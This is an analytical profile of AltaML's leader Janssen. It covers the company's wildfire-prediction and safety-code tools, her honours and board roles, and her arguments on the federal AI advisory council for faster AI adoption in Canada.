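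AltaML estimated that the tool could save $2 million to $5 million a year. According to Microsoft's *Fighting Canada's record wildfires with a combination of AI and intuition*, AltaML ran the model on past data and looked for days when it correctly predicted no fire but officers had paid for standby aircraft or equipment they didn't use. This is a reasonable way to find waste, but an officer who sends a helicopter home because of a "no fire" forecast will sometimes be wrong, and a full estimate would subtract the cost of those mistakes.

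Officers seem to have treated the tool with suitable caution. Janssen said they spent a whole fire season making their own decisions first, then comparing them with the model's forecasts and with what happened. Olivia Aftergood of Alberta Wildfire said that most duty officers and fire managers were using it in their planning by 2024, but stressed that people still make the decisions. She considered it particularly useful for new officers, who have not had decades to develop a feel for risk.

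### Safety-code enquiries

The safety-code assistant uses generative AI to write drafts, which a public servant still checks. Janssen said on the podcast that the assistant can draw only on the existing codes and cites the clause behind each answer.

Janssen spoke of response times falling from several weeks to two minutes, while GovLab's *2024–2025 Impact Report* describes a fall "from hours to minutes" in the time needed for research and a response. The two accounts may measure different things. The hours may be the work on one question, and the weeks mostly waiting. For example, if each answer took three hours to research and 40 questions were already waiting, one officer would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, to reach a new question. At two minutes each, the same queue would take 80 minutes. On this reading, two minutes is the time to handle an enquiry once someone opens it, and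 a builder would get a reply that fast only if an officer were free.

The citations make the human check practical because a reviewer can go straight to the clause. But a draft can quote a real clause correctly and still miss an exception elsewhere in the code, which a quick look at the cited passage won't reveal.

GovLab has since extended the idea to other laws and policies. Its Research Assistant handles 5,000 pages of material, and the lab reports efficiency gains of just over 10%. That is a much smaller improvement than a fall from weeks to minutes, but it is probably a better guide to what other offices can expect, since few jobs consist entirely of looking up rules.

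### Responsible AI, one use case at a time

AltaML has seven principles for responsible AI:

- Inclusivity: design for the full range of people the system will affect.
- Fairness: treat users ethically and without bias.
- Transparency: make clear where AI is involved and explain the reasoning behind its outputs.
- Accountability: give every AI-assisted decision an owner who must fix mistakes.
- Safety and security: make the system reliable and hard to manipulate.
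- Privacy and data protection: meet privacy requirements at every stage.
- Awareness and empowerment: help people understand the system and raise concerns about it.

The two government systems follow some of these principles well. Duty officers remain accountable for where they send crews, and the safety-code assistant shows its sources. Janssen does not make clear in her interviews whether builders know that AI drafted the replies they receive, which also matters for transparency.

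Janssen told Robins that AltaML applies the principles to each use case, at the start and throughout the project. She thinks it is too easy to call a whole industry unethical when a particular system might, for example, reduce that industry's carbon footprint. She also argued that colleagues with different politics and morals can still agree on the principles. Her approach allows a company to build systems that detect leaks or prevent accidents, which it could not do if it refused all oil and gas work.

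But the principles mostly govern how AltaML builds a system, and much of the disagreement about an industry is over what it produces. A hypothetical tool that predicts equipment failures at an oil sands mine could be fair, secure and transparent, and reduce emissions from each barrel. If it also made production cheaper and the mine produced more oil, total emissions could rise. Reviewers could approve that tool and ten more like it, one at a time, without considering their combined effect. This is a practical problem for AltaML because Suncor, an oil sands producer, joined the Applied AI Lab to look for competitive advantage.

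Janssen could reply that AltaML's newer attempt to measure its effects on people, prosperity and the planet would detect this. It might, if the company counted total emissions as well as emissions per barrel and was willing to turn down paid work because of the results.

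## Awards, board seats and advice to government

Janssen received four personal honours between 2021 and 2025 and was a finalist for another. Her biographies also credit her with an honour that AltaML won. The table lists the personal honours and the basis for each.

| Year | Honour | Giver | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Emerging Entrepreneur Award | Alberta Women Entrepreneurs | A strong business that could grow, with early success |
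| 2021 | Western finalist for the Start-Up Award, RBC Canadian Women Entrepreneur Awards | Women of Influence and the bank RBC | A profitable business built over three to five years |
| 2023 | Top 25 Women of Influence | Women of Influence | Achievements in the past year |
| 2023 | Lifetime Achievement Award, Women in AI of the Year | Women in AI | None given in the list of winners |
| 2025 | King Charles III Coronation Medal | Canada, through many nominators | A significant contribution to a province, region or community, or an achievement abroad |

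The provincial award has the clearest stated reasons. Alberta Women Entrepreneurs' *2021 AWE Awards Recipients Announced* (2021) cites AltaML's growth to more than 125 people in three cities and Janssen's wish to see more women in technology. The presenting sponsor was ATB, an AltaML client and a partner in its Calgary lab. The announcement doesn't identify who picked the winners, so this connection doesn't prove that ATB influenced the choice.

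Janssen was one of three regional finalists for the RBC award, which goes to the founder of a profitable business, according to Taproot Edmonton. AltaML does not publish its profits, so her being a finalist is at most weak evidence that the company was profitable by 2021.

Women of Influence runs the RBC awards and chooses the Top 25, so those two honours reflect one organisation's opinion of her. Its chief executive, Rumeet Billan, said in AltaML's press release that each woman on the 2023 list had made her mark in the previous year. For Janssen, Women of Influence cited the launch of GovLab.ai and her work with Cory to raise the profile of Alberta technology. That work may include AltaML's "I Heart AB Tech" campaign, which won a 2022 community-building award, according to ASTech's *AltaML*.

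Women of Influence also praised the couple for "challenging a regulatory body" in 2022. It did not name the regulator, explain the dispute or give the outcome, so the claim is too vague to count for or against her. AltaML's news list has no entry about the dispute that year.

Women in AI gave its "lifetime achievement" award to three women in 2023, one from each country in the North American competition. Janssen, one of the three, had led AltaML for only five years, but the award's full name suggests that it is closer to an annual prize. The other two were Constanza Gomez-Mont, founder of the Mexican organisation C Minds, and Merve Hickok, who chairs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in the United States. Celia Wanderley, by then AltaML's chief technology officer, was one of six winners in another category.

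In September 2020, AltaML announced its sponsorship of Women in AI and Janssen's place on the Canadian panel at the organisation's global summit. Women in AI gave her the award three years later, and AltaML's news list shows no later sponsorship. There is no evidence that the sponsorship influenced the result, but the organisation already knew her as a supporter when it chose her.

The Coronation Medal went to far more people, 30,000 in total according to the Governor General of Canada, with nominations from many organisations. The Governor General had 100 medals to award personally and held a ceremony on 20 February 2025, the month Janssen received hers. Janssen is not among the recipients listed in the Governor General of Canada's *King Charles III Coronation Medal* (2025), so someone else probably nominated her. Neither ISED nor Robins names the nominator in the biographies that mention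 the medal.

### Recognition that went to AltaML

Both biographies also say that the "RAI Institute" has recognised Janssen, and they connect this with her work to promote education about responsible AI. This almost certainly refers to an award that AltaML won in 2020 from AI Global, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI. The institute's *What's in a Name?* explains that AI Global later renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute. Janssen's September 2021 profile from Women of Influence still used the old name.

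AI Global gave AltaML its Start-Up Leader Award for responsible design work in financial, health and social services. It did not mention Janssen, although it could have honoured her personally, since two of the other four awards went to named individuals.

The award was partly for helping AI Global with its work. AltaML had tried out the Responsible AI Design Assistant, one of the non-profit's tools for managing AI projects. In AltaML's announcement, AI Global's executive director, Ashley Casovan, called the company's feedback "critical". The award is good evidence that AltaML took an early interest in responsible AI, but it is not an independent inspection of AltaML's systems.

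Forbes ranked AltaML 48th of 200 on its 2024 list of Canada's best startup employers, based on reputation, employee satisfaction and growth. AltaML announced the ranking under the inaccurate headline "AltaML Tops List of Canada's Best Startup Employers". LinkedIn had included the company among 15 rising Canadian startups a few months earlier.

Janssen is a member of the Forbes Technology Council. AltaML (2022) said that a review committee chose her for the depth and diversity of her experience, and that the criteria included business growth and personal achievements. Members can meet other executives in a private forum and work with editors on articles for the Forbes website. AltaML did not say whether members pay for these benefits, so it is hard to know how much of an honour an invitation is.

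### Board seats

Janssen's longest-documented directorship is at Edmonton Unlimited, the city's innovation agency, which used the placeholder name Innovate Edmonton until 2022. The agency coaches founders and helps them find money and customers. According to Edmonton Unlimited, the agency began in May 2020 and city council selected its first board. BetaKit's *Catherine Warren named CEO of new Innovate Edmonton* lists Janssen on that board, whose members other than the chair joined in August. The city had approved $5 million a year for the agency.

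She has also been a director of the Council of Canadian Innovators (CCI), which lobbies for Canadian technology companies. Her biographies wrongly call it the Canadian Council of Innovators. The earliest dated mention of her seat is from March 2023. A February 2024 biography from GLOBE Series, a conference organiser, omits it, but biographies from 2025 or later list it again. She may have left and returned, or the organiser may have shortened the text.

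Mitacs appears with the other two boards in March 2023 and in an undated Vector Institute biography, but not in the GLOBE Series biography or later ones, so she probably left the Mitacs board between March 2023 and February 2024. Her roles at two of GovLab's partners probably overlapped for less than two years. The biographies don't mention whether she recused herself from Mitacs's decisions about GovLab, the usual way to handle the conflict.

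She seems to have stopped chairing Junior Achievement of Northern Alberta and NWT before the other directorships began. Adams wrote about the role in the past tense in September 2020, without giving dates.

She therefore probably still sits on two boards, Edmonton Unlimited and CCI. Even this is uncertain, because the evidence is her ISED biography, which in August 2026 also gave what was probably an outdated job title. Another undated biography, from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, lists her as a member of the "Future of AI Council". It does not identify who runs that council, and ISED's overview of federal AI advisory bodies does not list it.

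### The federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence

Janssen joined the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence when the federal government reorganised it in March 2025. Since 2019, the council's general task has been to advise on Canada's strengths in AI, on economic growth and on whether the technology reflects Canadian values. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* that the new members would help identify what was slowing adoption and how Canada should build and use computing power for AI. Janssen expected "the industry voices" to push for moving quickly.

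The government set up a separate Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group to advise federal policymakers and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the dangers of AI. The institute studies AI risks and tests new models. The group's chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Université de Montréal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and has called on governments to do more about potentially catastrophic risks. Other members named at its launch included Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, Joëlle Pineau of McGill University and Meta, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who had worked on tests for deception and sabotage at the AI company Anthropic.

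Having two bodies gives safety researchers their own forum, but people discussing adoption could hear fewer objections as a result. Ottawa reduced that risk by putting Bengio on both. Elissa Strome, who oversees the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at the research organisation CIFAR, also belongs to both.

The ISED list from August 2026 shows 11 council members. Five, including Janssen, work for companies, and another five come from CIFAR and the three national AI institutes. The last is Natiea Vinson, chief executive of the First Nations Technology Council. Olivier Blais of Moov AI and Diane Gutiw of the consulting firm CGI are the co-chairs, both from companies.

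A less obvious imbalance among the company members is that only Canadian Tire is there mainly as a buyer of AI. Moov AI, CGI, AltaML and the model developer Cohere all sell AI products or services. Sellers know which deals fell through but know less than the customers about why. A council trying to explain slow adoption would learn more by adding a few members who had decided against buying.

In September 2025 Ottawa added another group of advisers, a temporary AI Strategy Task Force, which finished its work after the government launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October that year. Its subjects include faster AI adoption, support for leading Canadian companies, Canadian-controlled AI infrastructure, and safety.

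ISED says the National Council will build on the work of the existing advisory council "rather than replace" it. Janssen's council therefore continues, but the newer body, which has the prime minister's backing, covers much of the same subject. It is unclear whether she also belongs to the National Council, because ISED's overview doesn't name its members and her last known federal biography predates the launch.

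### Her case for faster adoption

Janssen's main public argument is that Canada is good at AI research but poor at making money from it. She told Robins that the country has invested heavily for decades and trains graduates whom other countries envy, but that it turns too little of the research into products and its industries adopt AI too slowly to remain competitive. She gives this as a reason for sitting on the federal council.

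She does not think the technology has to improve before companies can use it. She told Robins that the machine learning methods AltaML had relied on only two years before the interview were already known as "classic", yet few organisations had adopted even those. If she is right, a company waiting for a better model often does not need one, because an older method could already predict its equipment failures or sort its records.

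Her most specific evidence is about sales. At a Calgary summit on productivity in October 2024, she said that selling AI took 18 months in Canada and four in the United States, according to AltaML's summary of a report by The Logic. To see why this matters to a small company, suppose it spends $50,000 a month on the people pursuing one sale. The cost before any revenue arrives would be

18 × $50,000 = $900,000 in Canada

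4 × $50,000 = $200,000 in the United States.

A startup with half a million dollars could survive the wait in the United States but not in Canada. Such long delays could also push Canadian founders to look for their first customers abroad, which would leave Canadian industry further behind.

However, the summary doesn't give a source for the two figures or identify the buyers. AltaML's Canadian clients include a bank, an oil producer and a provincial government, and such organizations would be slow to sign contracts in most countries. Comparing them with small American technology firms would exaggerate the national difference. A fair test would compare similar buyers, such as two banks of about the same size, considering similar products.

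Janssen thinks fear is a large part of the problem, partly because it stops finished systems from reaching users. In a January 2025 interview with Digital Journal, she discussed Canadian companies that use AI but refuse to talk about it. In its headline, Digital Journal attributed their silence to "fear and profit protection". The profit motive is easy to understand, since a company that has found a cheaper way to work has little reason to tell its competitors.

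This silence complicates her argument, because if companies hide what they are doing, adoption is higher than it looks, and some of the gap with other countries may be a difference in publicity. But secrecy also slows adoption, since cautious executives want to see the technology work at a similar company first. Publishing a few results, including failures, would help more than general encouragement.

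Some hesitation is also sensible. Alberta's wildfire officers spent a fire season testing AltaML's forecasts, which taught them when to trust the tool. Anyone measuring only the speed of adoption would count that season as a delay.

Janssen has also argued for changes to the Scientific Research and Experimental Development tax credit, which lowers the cost of research and development that companies do in Canada. In February 2024 she and other Canadian technology chief executives wrote in The Globe and Mail that the government should stop using the credit to subsidise foreign companies and should support domestic ones. They reasoned that if a foreign company does its research in Canada and owns the result, Canadian taxpayers help pay for a product whose profits may go elsewhere.

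The proposal's main difficulty is that foreign companies also employ Canadian researchers. If a smaller credit led those companies to move the work abroad, Canada would lose the jobs and some of the experience that employees later take to domestic startups. The proposal makes most sense if Canadian companies would use the money for research they could not otherwise afford.

AltaML would benefit from much of what Janssen recommends. It sells AI to Canadian organisations, so it would earn more if they bought faster, and a tax credit that favoured domestic companies could help it compete. She may still be right, and after years of trying to sell AI in Canada she knows things about the market that academics may not. The council's membership list names her employer, so officials can take her interest into account, but they should still check her sales figures against what buyers report.

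### Responsible AI and the argument about safety

Janssen wants Canada to become the global leader in responsible AI, so that buyers everywhere would trust a system because it was Canadian. Her ambition is commercial as well as ethical, since this reputation would help Canadian companies compete with American firms that have far more money.

She has also argued that women should help decide how AI develops. "AI is disruptive," she said in a 2021 news release quoted by Taproot Edmonton, and she considered it "hugely important for women to be at the table". AltaML offered flexible hours and the option to work from home, which she thought particularly helpful to women.

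Canada has a national reputation for responsible AI but little law to support it. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Ottawa continued to rely on a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, introduced in September 2023. AltaML has signed the code, as have Cohere, IBM and others. In March 2025 the innovation department published guidance on meeting the code's commitments to safety, testing and transparency.

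Signing the code makes AltaML's promises public, so clients can hold it to them. But a buyer in another country cannot tell from a signature whether a company tested a particular system well. Janssen's plan would be more convincing with independent checks, such as the certification that the Responsible AI Institute began trying out when it changed its name. If some Canadian companies failed to get certified, the certificate would do more for the country's reputation than a code anyone can sign.

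When Ottawa announced the safety group, Janssen told Hemmadi that "there's still so much fear around the technology". She hoped the group would show how to deal with the risks instead of creating new worries. Other startup leaders had complained that the government focused too much on risk, while some researchers had warned that companies were ignoring safety in pursuit of profit.

Duvenaud also said that researchers in both industry and universities were reluctant to think about what would happen if they succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match and then exceed human abilities. One problem he mentioned was job losses from automation. "No one actually has a good plan, and it should be alarming," he told Hemmadi.

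He and Janssen were partly talking about different things. A much more capable system might become dangerous, but that is no reason for a forestry department to reject a tool that estimates where wildfires will start. Janssen's complaint about fear is strongest in cases like this, where an organisation can test a narrow system on its own records and keep a person in charge.

Her hope for the safety group is harder to defend. The group advises the government on what could go wrong, and honest advice will sometimes make people more worried. If its members held back a warning because it might slow sales, companies would have less reason to believe them when they said a system was safe. Duvenaud wanted the group to study AI's long-term effects on society as well as immediate regulatory questions, and it could do so without telling anyone to stop using AI tools such as wildfire maps.
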